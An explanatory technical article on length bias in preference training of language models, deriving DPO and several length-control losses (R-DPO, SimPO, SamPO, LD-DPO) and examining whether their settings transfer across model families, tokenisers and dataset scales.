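# Do length-control methods for preference optimisation transfer across model families and sizes?

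## What is length bias, and how does preference training produce it?

Developers train large language models in stages. A model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. It then learns from example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Finally, it learns from comparisons in which people or another model mark the better of two answers to the same prompt. This last stage, preference training, usually makes answers more useful, but it also tends to make them longer. Length bias is the tendency of a reward, a judge or a trained model to favour longer answers more than their quality warrants. Length control is any change to the data, the reward or the training loss that aims to reduce this bias. Researchers have proposed many such changes and shown that most of them work on a handful of models. Whether the effect transfers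 to a different model, size or dataset depends a good deal on where the extra length comes from.

Commercial assistants show the problem. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, gave 76 assistants 304 prompts that need only a short answer, and counted the characters beyond a minimal correct reply. When asked about the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave only the planet's name, while Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 added diameters and comparisons with the Earth. Median excess length differed by an order of magnitude between models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the tersest overall. Borisov and colleagues conclude that verbosity comes from post-training and is not an inevitable result of scale. That seems likely, though they compared finished products whose training recipes are mostly secret.

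### From comparisons to a trained model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). To turn pairs into a training signal, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives every answer a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and makes the probability of a win depend only on the difference between two rewards:

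$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time; a lead of 1 gives the better one about 73%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts by fitting a reward model to the pairs. This is a network $r_\phi$ with adjustable parameters $\phi$, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

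where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the dataset $D$. A reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$ is its probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the first distribution has moved from the second, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Training needs this penalty because the reward model is only a proxy for human judgement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model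 in place of human judges, trained proxies on its labels, and measured how pushing a proxy's score too high can lower the gold score.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the derivation. The objective above has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

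in which $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute that sum in practice. But solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, and since $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula yields the DPO loss:

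$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)\big], \qquad \Delta = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

The two terms in $\Delta$ are the implicit rewards of the two answers, and $\Delta$ is the margin between them. Nothing in the derivation requires long answers.

### Labels that favour longer answers

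Length bias can enter through the preference labels. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that each DPO update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, so if chosen answers are systematically longer, the updates encourage verbosity.

In the standard preference datasets, however, chosen answers are only slightly longer than rejected ones. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park et al., 2024) reports the gap for Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues and for Reddit TL;DR, a collection of summaries of Reddit posts. In HH, chosen answers average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7; in TL;DR, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. These gaps of about 5% and 8% equal roughly a twentieth of a standard deviation in length in HH and a fifth in TL;DR. Yet when Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small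 open model, with ordinary DPO on these data, its answers averaged about twice the length of those in the datasets, so something in training must have amplified the gap.

In RLHF, the reward model is one thing that amplifies length bias. In the main historical study, *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B with PPO in three settings: WebGPT (long answers to open questions, with human labels), Stack (technical questions, with upvotes as labels) and RLCD (dialogues with synthetic labels). To separate length from other factors, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each bin, because that part of the gain cannot come from a shift towards longer bins. They also ran PPO with no learned reward, using only a score that peaks when the answer reaches a target length.

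| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was the chosen one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Mean tokens, before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the SFT model, standard PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the SFT model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

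On WebGPT, almost the whole reward gain came from writing more. On Stack, the SFT model's answers were already close to the length limit, leaving PPO little room to add tokens, which may explain why the result there looks better. The last two rows need more care because simulated annotators decided the wins and may themselves favour length. Singhal and colleagues checked this by sampling eight answers from the SFT model and keeping the longest. On WebGPT, these averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the PPO model trained only to increase length won 56% with 118 tokens. Training on a length reward therefore reproduced the benefit of RLHF, but choosing the longest SFT answers did not. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty blocked repetitive padding and pushed the model towards more descriptive text.

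The reward models learned a much stronger preference for length than the labels contained. Even on WebGPT, the dataset with the weakest skew towards longer answers, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72 across eight answers to the same prompt. The models ranked most training pairs with almost no confidence. When they were confident, they mostly preferred the longer answer, including in many pairs they ranked wrongly. Balancing the data by length removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack but left it at 0.62 on RLCD. No intervention Singhal and colleagues tried worked in all three settings, an early sign that a length fix may not transfer from one setting to another.

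### A loss that adds up tokens

DPO has no separate reward model to blame. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, locate a second cause in the loss. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the margin is a difference between two sums of unequal length:

$$\Delta = \beta\,\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T_w} d_t(y_w) - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} d_t(y_l)\Big)$$

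Let $T_w$ and $T_l$ be the token counts of the chosen and rejected answers, and let $d_t(y)$ be the log of the ratio between the trained and reference models' probabilities for the token at position $t$ of answer $y$, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. An answer's implicit reward is $\beta$ times the sum of $d_t(y)$ over its tokens. If $\beta = 0.1$, $T_w = 200$, $T_l = 100$, and training has raised the log-probability of every token in both answers by 0.05, the implicit reward is 1.0 for the chosen answer and 0.5 for the rejected one. The chosen answer's reward is 0.5 higher only because the answer is longer, and it would be 0.5 lower if the lengths were swapped.

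Lu and colleagues argue that pairs with a long chosen answer therefore get too high a reward and contribute too much to training. The second half of that argument is less secure than the first. The gradient of the loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,(g_w - g_l)\big],$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected answer. The weight $\sigma(-\Delta)$ falls as the margin grows: 0.38 for a lead of 0.5, against 0.62 for a deficit of 0.5. An inflated margin thus damps the update. What works in favour of length is the difference $g_w - g_l$, where a long chosen answer supplies more token terms than a short rejected one. Algebra alone does not settle which effect wins.

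Lu and colleagues drew two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The chosen answer was always longer in one subset and always shorter in the other. They trained Tulu2-13B, an open SFT model, on each, and it averaged 51.0 over five benchmarks after the "long" subset and 40.6 after the "short" one. Pairs in which the shorter answer won may differ in other ways too, but when they used the same "short" pairs and computed the loss on equal numbers of tokens from each answer, the score rose to 49.7. Much of the drop therefore came from the loss function. These are accuracy scores, so they are only indirect evidence about what makes answers grow longer.

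Reinforcement learning can also produce length bias. *CAPE* (2025) reports that Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that GRPO, a common algorithm for training reasoning models, divides the learning signal by answer length. A long wrong answer then receives a smaller penalty per token than a short wrong one. Dividing by length therefore causes verbosity in GRPO, although several DPO methods use it to reduce verbosity.

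### Extrapolation beyond the data

Neither of the causes described so far explains why trained models write answers longer than nearly everything they trained on. In one DPO run on HH, Park and colleagues found that answers grew to almost twice the length of the SFT model's within the first 10% of an epoch (one pass through the data). The win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept rising. Runs with a smaller $\beta$, which lets the model move further from its reference, produced longer answers.

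Park and colleagues then found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset. On answers the trained models had written, length accounted for 30 to 46% of its variance. They interpreted this as extrapolation, in which a weak association in the data becomes a strong one outside it. But some of the contrast probably does not depend on what the model learned about length. On a model's own answers, the average log-ratio at each token is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so longer answers accumulate more implicit reward anyway. With this evidence, it is hard to separate the effect of the summed loss from that of extrapolation.

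Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, explain why DPO can shift probability to answers outside its training data. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, the reference model gives them equal probability, and the data contain two contradictory labels, A over B and B over A. Any model that gives A and B equal probability minimises the loss, even one that puts nearly all its probability on C, which no annotator saw. Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so the loss leaves much of the model's distribution unconstrained. This doesn't explain why the shift should favour longer answers. Rafailov and colleagues hypothesise that when capacity or the KL budget is tight, a model relies on simple features, and length is among the simplest.

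### When the longer answer is better

A length-control method should not simply make answers shorter, because an answer may be long for good reason. A proof needs its steps, and a summary that omits the main point is too short. Singhal and colleagues accept that optimising for length may be legitimate where it brings more information. *BA-DPO* (2026) argues that length has no natural target in MultiPref, a human-annotated preference dataset, because the longer answer is sometimes the better one. A correction can also go too far. In *BA-DPO*'s tests, R-DPO, which adds a length term to the DPO loss, left the model favouring the shorter answer.

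Lu and colleagues got extremely short answers, averaging 15 tokens, when they trained Pythia 2.8B on HH with SimPO, a length-normalised loss. In one example, the model wrote only "Sure!" where the annotators' chosen answer offered to send some links. GPT-4 still preferred the model's answers to the SFT model's in 79% of comparisons, so the win rate did not reveal the problem. On TL;DR, the same method produced terse, sometimes ungrammatical summaries, and its win rate was 33%.

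### Why the model family could matter

Model families differ in pretraining data, tokeniser and earlier post-training, and each could change the effect of a length-control method. The clearest hint concerns post-training. After ordinary DPO on the same UltraFeedback data, Tulu2-13B, which had only been through SFT, went from 262 to 372 tokens per answer, while Llama3-8B-Instruct went from 421 to 422. Lu and colleagues attribute Llama's stability to Meta's earlier preference training. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the two models also differ in size and tokeniser. If it is right, a length penalty tuned on Tulu would have no new growth to remove in Llama and would make its answers shorter than they were before DPO.

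The tokeniser matters because most methods count tokens. The same paragraph may be 300 tokens long in one model family and 250 in another, so a fixed penalty per token would be a fifth larger in the first. Borisov and colleagues counted characters for this reason. Pretraining data also shape the reference model's probabilities. If formulaic closing paragraphs are already likely under that model, adding them increases KL divergence only slightly.

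Reward models vary as well, even in the direction of their length bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested several on school mathematics problems, with the correct solution written either concisely or verbosely. A reward model built on DeBERTa, an older and smaller architecture, picked the correct solution 84% of the time when it was verbose and 50% when it was concise. Three others picked it more often when it was concise. Accuracy rose from 71% on verbose solutions to 85% on concise ones for Skywork's 8B reward model built on Qwen, from 68% to 75% for its Llama-based counterpart, and from 56% to 81% for an AllenAI model also built on Llama. On these problems, a length penalty would help the DeBERTa model and make the other three worse.

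## How do the methods change the training loss?

Length-normalised DPO, R-DPO, SimPO, SamPO and LD-DPO all keep the form of DPO's loss, $-\mathbb{E}[\log\sigma(\text{margin})]$, but change the margin. This changes each pair's gradient weight, $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, and how much each token contributes to the gradient.

An invented pair makes the methods easier to compare. The chosen answer has 300 tokens with a mean log-ratio $d_t$ of 0.05, the rejected answer has 100 tokens with a mean of 0.02, and $\beta$ is 0.1. DPO's implicit rewards are $0.1 \times 300 \times 0.05 = 1.5$ and $0.1 \times 100 \times 0.02 = 0.2$, giving a margin of 1.3 and a weight of 0.21. Swapping the lengths but keeping the means changes the rewards to 0.5 and 0.6, the margin to −0.1 and the weight to 0.52. Training has favoured the chosen answer by the same 0.03 per token in both cases, but DPO ranks the pair correctly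 only when the chosen answer is longer.

### R-DPO: a price for every token

Park and colleagues derive R-DPO by adding a length penalty to the RLHF objective. With $|y|$ for the number of tokens in answer $y$ and $\alpha$ for the penalty per token, the model should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big).$$

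The penalty simply joins the reward, so the exact solution keeps the form it has in DPO:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\alpha|y|)/\beta}$$

Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \alpha|y| + \beta\log Z(x).$$

In the Bradley-Terry formula $Z(x)$ cancels again, and the length terms stay:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\Delta + \alpha(T_w - T_l)\big)\big]$$

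The reward $r$ behind the annotators' choices includes whatever they award for length. The term $\alpha|y|$ accounts for part of that reward, so the model has to learn only the rest. This is why the term has a plus sign, even though adding it gives a long chosen answer an even larger margin. A pair gets a small weight when the longer answer wins, because length already explains much of the win, and a large weight when the shorter answer wins despite its length. Park and colleagues describe the term as a learning rate for each example.

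With $\alpha = 0.01$, the difference of 200 tokens shifts the margin by 2. When the chosen answer is the longer one, the margin rises from 1.3 to 3.3 and the pair's weight is 0.036. When it is the shorter one, the margin falls from −0.1 to −2.1 and the weight is 0.89. R-DPO weights the two cases differently even before the first update, when every log-ratio is zero. At that point its weights are 0.12 and 0.88, while DPO gives all pairs a weight of 0.5.

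The coefficient $\alpha$ is the reward subtracted for each token. At $\alpha = 0.01$, an extra 100 tokens reduce the reward by 1. A reward lead of 1 corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons, so the longer answer must be good enough to win 73% of the time before the penalty just to offset it. The formula for $\pi^*$ also shows that each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{-\alpha/\beta}$. At the same $\alpha$, this factor is 0.90 for $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.82 for $\beta = 0.05$. Halving $\beta$ without changing $\alpha$ therefore doubles the penalty in the exponent.

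The length penalty and a large $\beta$ both shorten answers, but a large $\beta$ does so by limiting every kind of change from the reference model. On both HH and TL;DR, Park and colleagues found that penalised runs with a small $\beta$ produced answers about as short as unpenalised runs with $\beta = 0.5$, but moved further from the reference model and won significantly more comparisons.

### Averaging over tokens

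Dividing by length is an old idea in this field. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes two ranking losses from around the time of DPO, RRHF and PRO, that already compared answers by their average log-probability per token. The same step in DPO gives the length-normalised margin

$$\Delta_{\text{avg}} = \beta\,\Big(\frac{1}{T_w}\sum_{t=1}^{T_w} d_t(y_w) - \frac{1}{T_l}\sum_{t=1}^{T_l} d_t(y_l)\Big),$$

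whose only hyperparameter is $\beta$. In the example it is $0.1 \times (0.05 - 0.02) = 0.003$, whichever answer is longer.

Averaging removes the bias, but it also raises the weight from DPO's 0.21 to 0.499. To bring the weight back down to 0.21, the mean log-ratios would have to differ by 13. Compared with the reference model, the trained model would then have raised the probability of chosen tokens relative to rejected ones by an average factor of several hundred thousand. At DPO's usual $\beta$, the averaged loss therefore gives nearly the same weight to pairs the model has learned and pairs it has not. A $\beta$ of about 20 would restore a useful range of weights.

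Lu and colleagues kept $\beta$ at its usual size and multiplied the averaged margin by $(T_w + T_l)/2$, the mean length of the two answers. They call this version DPO-SANorm. In the example the factor is 200, the margin 0.6 and the weight 0.35 in both cases. Rescaling does have a side effect in the gradient, where each token of the 300-token answer now counts 200/300, or 0.67, and each token of the 100-token answer counts 2. (In their results, Lu and colleagues use the label "length-normed DPO" for R-DPO, which does not divide anything by length.)

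### SimPO: no reference model

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, also average over tokens, but they use the trained model's log-probabilities and leave out the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{T_w}\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \frac{\beta}{T_l}\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x) - \gamma\Big)\Big]$$

The hyperparameters are $\beta$ and a target margin $\gamma$, the lead at which a pair's weight falls to one half. *RainbowPO* (2024), which covers many such losses in one framework, lists the three differences between this loss and DPO: length normalisation, a margin, and no reference model.

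The reference model is dropped because the finished model doesn't use it to write answers. DPO can therefore rank a pair correctly by implicit reward even when the model gives the rejected answer a higher average log-probability than the chosen one. Meng and colleagues found this mismatch in almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that a DPO model ranked correctly.

SimPO uses log-probabilities, which cannbe recovered from log-ratios alone, so this example uses separate numbers. Suppose the mean token log-probability is −0.9 for the chosen answer (a typical token probability of 0.41) and −1.1 for the rejected one (0.33). With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the expression inside the sigmoid is $2 \times (-0.9 + 1.1) - 1 = -0.6$, and the weight is 0.65. Given these means, the answers' lengths do not affect either result. The model ranks the pair correctly, but the scaled difference of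 0.4 is below the target of 1, so training continues to increase it.

Without a reference model, the division by length is essential. The summed log-probabilities of the 300-token chosen answer and the 100-token rejected answer would be −270 and −110, so the chosen answer would trail by 160 although its tokens are likelier on average. With the lengths swapped, the sums would be −90 and −330, and the chosen answer would lead by 240. Even at $\beta = 0.1$, the weights of the two pairs would be practically 1 and 0, so only pairs with a long chosen answer would train the model. DPO avoids this extreme because the reference model's log-probabilities cancel most of the sums. On held-out answers, Meng and colleagues found a rank correlation between average log-probability and length of 0.82 for SimPO without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO.

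Changing this correlation does not consistently shorten answers. Meng and colleagues removed the normalisation for two versions of Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter open model, and compared answer lengths on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 open-ended prompts. Answers became 26% longer in the version that had only been through SFT on open data, and 6% shorter in the version that started from Mistral's own chat model.

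### SamPO and LD-DPO: counting fewer tokens

SamPO, the method that Lu and colleagues propose, keeps DPO's sums but computes both over the same number of tokens. That number is the length of the shorter answer, $T_m = \min(T_w, T_l)$:

$$\Delta_{\text{Sam}} = \beta\,\Big(\sum_{t\in A_w} d_t(y_w) - \sum_{t\in A_l} d_t(y_l)\Big)$$

Here $A_w$ and $A_l$ are sets of $T_m$ token positions drawn at random from each answer. SamPO's only hyperparameter is $\beta$. In the example, it uses all 100 tokens of the shorter answer and a random 100 of the 300 in the longer one. The expected margin is therefore $0.1 \times (5 - 2) = 0.3$ whichever answer is longer, and the weight at that margin is 0.43.

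The actual margin depends on which tokens are drawn. If the log-ratios of single tokens had a standard deviation of 0.5, the margin would vary by about 0.4 from draw to draw when the longer answer is the chosen one, which is more than its mean. In a single pass through the data, 200 of the longer answer's tokens would contribute nothing. Lu and colleagues accept this because they think averaging removes informative variation between tokens. In their comparison on Tulu2-13B, sampling did better on quality: SamPO reached a length-controlled win rate (a win rate statistically adjusted for length) of 17.6%, against 14.5% for DPO-SANorm, which uses averaging. But averaging limited length more, with answers of 283 tokens on average against SamPO's 339.

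Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, take a more gradual approach with LD-DPO. They split the longer answer at the length of the shorter one and discount everything after that point. They call the discount $\alpha$; writing it as $\lambda$ avoids confusion with R-DPO's penalty. The log-likelihood of an answer of length $T$ becomes

$$\log\hat\pi(y|x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T_m}\log\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t}) + \lambda\sum_{t=T_m+1}^{T}\log\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t}), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1,$$

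where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. This quantity replaces the ordinary log-likelihood in the DPO loss, and the hyperparameters are $\beta$ and $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the method is DPO. At $\lambda = 0$ it looks only at what *Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), which applies LD-DPO to reasoning models, calls the common length.

In the example, suppose the log-ratios are spread evenly across the tokens and $\lambda = 0.5$. The first 100 tokens of the chosen answer contribute 5 and the other 200 contribute half of 10, so its reward is 1.0 and the margin is 0.8. With the lengths swapped, the rewards are 0.5 and 0.4 and the margin is 0.1. This calculation discounts the log-probabilities of both the trained model and the reference model. If an implementation discounted only the trained model's, and the extra tokens had a log-probability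 of about −1 each, the longer answer's reward would rise by 10.

LD-DPO always discounts the end of a long answer, whereas SamPO samples from the whole answer. At $\lambda = 0$, a mistake in the last paragraph of a long answer would not be penalised. Liu, Bai and colleagues similarly argue that the best $\lambda$ is above zero because the extra text also reflects real preferences. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, answers became clearly shorter as they lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.5, but only a little shorter between 0.5 and 0. They conclude that the preference for verbosity is gone by 0.5, but the formula has no such threshold. In the example, the gap between the two margins is $1.4\lambda$, which shrinks steadily to zero as $\lambda$ falls, so the plateau must come from how the model responds to training.

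| Loss | Margin, chosen answer longer | Weight | Margin, rejected answer longer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.3 | 0.21 | −0.1 | 0.52 |
| R-DPO, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 3.3 | 0.036 | −2.1 | 0.89 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 0.003 | 0.50 | 0.003 | 0.50 |
| DPO-SANorm | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| SamPO (expected margin) | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| LD-DPO, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.1 | 0.48 |

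Most of these methods try to treat pairs with a short winner and pairs with a long winner more alike. R-DPO instead widens the difference between them, so that pairs with a short winner dominate the loss. Averaging and sampling aim to remove length bias from the margin, whereas R-DPO compensates for it and so can overcorrect more easily.

### Do pairs with a long chosen answer dominate?

Lu and colleagues claim that pairs whose chosen answer is the longer one contribute too much to training. In the example, DPO gives such a pair a weight of 0.21, compared with 0.52 when the chosen answer is the shorter one, which counts against the claim.

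Multiplying the weight by the token count gives a rough measure of the total push on an answer, assuming every token's gradient has the same size and direction. In the example, the upward push on the chosen answer is $0.21 \times 300 \approx 64$ when it is the longer one and $0.52 \times 100 \approx 52$ when it is the shorter one. The downward push on the rejected answer is 21 in the first case and 157 in the second. The sizes of the two pushes add up to 86 for the pair with the long chosen answer and 210 for the other pair. So the claim fails here, although the long chosen answer gets slightly more upward push than the short one.

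The result reverses if the log-ratios are negative. Suppose training has lowered the probability of both answers, so that the mean log-ratio per token is −0.02 for the chosen answer and −0.05 for the rejected one. The chosen answer's advantage per token is still 0.03, but extra tokens now reduce an answer's reward, so the margin is −0.1 when the chosen answer is long and 1.3 when it is short.

| Mean log-ratios | Longer answer | DPO weight | Push up on chosen | Push down on rejected |
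|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.02 | Chosen | 0.21 | 64 | 21 |
| 0.05 and 0.02 | Rejected | 0.52 | 52 | 157 |
| −0.02 and −0.05 | Chosen | 0.52 | 157 | 52 |
| −0.02 and −0.05 | Rejected | 0.21 | 21 | 64 |

When probabilities fall, pairs with a long chosen answer do dominate, but because DPO underestimates their reward. This case is realistic, since Meng and colleagues cite earlier work in which preference training widened the margin without effectively raising the probability of the chosen answers.

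The same figures give a rough estimate of whether answers should grow longer. Every token except the last also continues the answer, so the push up minus the push down approximates the pressure towards length. At the start of training, when the weights are both 0.5, this pressure exists if the chosen answer is longer in more than half of the pairs. That fits Park and colleagues' finding that answers lengthened within the first tenth of an epoch. Later, if the log-ratios are positive as in the example, the chosen answer would have to be longer in more than 71% of pairs for the pressure to continue. If they are negative, 29% would be enough. The share was between 56% and 63% in the datasets of Singhal and colleagues, so the sign of the log-ratios could determine whether answers grow. The thresholds are rough because real token gradients differ in size and partly cancel.

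Liu, Bai and colleagues offer another proof that DPO favours long chosen answers. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probability of each whole answer and find that the ratio of the two derivatives is

$$\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}.$$

Long answers have tiny probabilities, so the derivative with respect to the probability of a long chosen answer is enormous. If every token had a log-probability of −1, the ratio for the example pair would be $e^{200}$, or about $10^{87}$. The derivation is correct, but training updates the model's parameters and does not adjust whole-answer probabilities directly. The chain rule multiplies each derivative by the gradient of $\pi_\theta(y|x)$, which equals $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ times the gradient of its logarithm. The probabilities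 cancel, so both log-probability gradients have the same coefficient, $\beta\sigma(-\Delta)$, and only the difference in token counts remains. Meng and colleagues make the safer claim that longer sequences receive larger updates, which is true of both chosen and rejected answers.

An experiment by Liu, Bai and colleagues also shows that long chosen answers are not the only cause of DPO's long answers. They trained Llama3-8B-Instruct with the LD-DPO discount on only the chosen or only the rejected answer in each pair. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO's answers averaged 393 tokens. Discounting only chosen answers reduced this to 352, discounting only rejected answers to 351, and discounting both to 308. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions, discounting only rejected answers cut the length by 40 tokens, compared with 21 for discounting only chosen answers.

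Discounting long rejected answers made the model less verbose, although token count alone would suggest the opposite, because a discount weakens the push against the extra tokens. Negative log-ratios could explain this result. In the last row of the table above, a discount of 0.5 lowers the margin from 1.3 to 0.8 and raises the weight from 0.21 to 0.31, so the push towards the short chosen answer grows by about half, while the push against the long rejected answer hardly changes. This explanation is an inference from a single model, and plotting the log-ratios during training would test it.

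### Why the settings may not transfer

R-DPO's $\alpha$ is the most sensitive of these hyperparameters to a change of tokeniser because its unit is reward per token. The log-probability of a whole text depends only loosely on how a tokeniser divides it, so $\Delta$ should stay roughly the same, but $\alpha(T_w - T_l)$ will change because it grows with the token count.

Typical answer length matters more. Park and colleagues compared length distributions with $\alpha = 0.01$ on HH and $\alpha = 0.05$ on TL;DR. The lengths of chosen answers have a standard deviation of 74 tokens in HH and 14 in TL;DR, so $\alpha$ times one standard deviation was 0.74 in HH and 0.70 in TL;DR. This suggests setting $\alpha$ in inverse proportion to the spread of lengths. However, the paper doesn't settle the matter, because it also gives values of 0.2 and 0.5 for its win-rate tests on TL;DR, and at 0.5 the same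 product would be 7.

When answers are long, a length penalty can in effect remove pairs from the dataset if the chosen answer is the longer one. Liu, Bai and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.05$ for R-DPO on UltraFeedback, and Meng and colleagues searched values from 0.05 to 1. For the example pair, 0.05 adds 10 to the margin when the chosen answer is longer, and the pair's weight drops to about 0.00001. A researcher who carries a penalty over from short summaries to long chat answers may therefore train almost entirely on pairs where the shorter answer was chosen.

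The reward scale against which $\alpha$ is set also depends on the labels. If annotators prefer one answer 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry reward gap is 1. If a more consistent AI judge prefers it 95% of the time, the gap is 2.9, so the same penalty per token would be about a third as large relative to the gap.

Methods without a penalty term still depend on scale through $\beta$. SamPO corrects for a difference in length between two answers, but not for their overall length. With the example's log-ratios, two answers of 1,000 tokens each would have a margin of 3.0 and a weight of 0.05 under DPO, SamPO and LD-DPO. A $\beta$ that worked for short answers therefore makes the weights shrink sooner on a dataset of long ones. Averaging avoids this but makes the loss depend on the tokeniser. If the same total log-ratio is spread over 250 tokens instead of 300, its mean is a fifth larger, and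 $\beta$ would need to be smaller to compensate.

SimPO has this dependence on the tokeniser as well as one on the starting model. DPO begins with a weight of 0.5 for every pair, because the trained and reference models are then identical. SimPO begins with whatever log-probabilities the starting model assigns. If another model gave the chosen answer −1.1 per token and the rejected one −0.9, the initial weight would be 0.80 instead of 0.65. The quotient $\gamma/\beta$ expresses the target as a gap in mean token log-probability, which makes Meng and colleagues' tuned settings comparable:

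| Starting model | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Target gap $\gamma/\beta$ | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | $3\times10^{-7}$ |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | $5\times10^{-7}$ |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | $6\times10^{-7}$ |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | $1\times10^{-6}$ |
| Llama-3-Instruct, pairs labelled by a stronger reward model | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | $1\times10^{-6}$ |

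The target is almost seven times as large for Mistral-Base as for Mistral-Instruct, two models that share an architecture and a tokeniser. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5 for all four original setups, yet both their Mistral values lie outside that range. For Llama-3-Instruct, they changed only the reward model that labelled the pairs, and then used a $\beta$ four times as large. Some of this variation may be noise from the search, and the recommended range may work nearly as well. Still, the table gives little reason to expect one setting to suit a new model.

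SimPO also has no reference model, so its loss does not measure how far the model has moved from its starting point, and $\beta$ only scales the margin. Meng and colleagues found that the KL divergence stayed reasonably small in practice, which they credit to a low learning rate, varied preference data and the robustness of large pretrained models. They warn that without an explicit constraint, a model could in principle reach a low loss while its answers degenerate. A new user would have to reproduce these conditions along with $\beta$ and $\gamma$, which may be difficult with a small model or a narrow dataset. The 15-token answers that Lu and colleagues got from Pythia 2.8B could be an example, although they did not isolate the cause.

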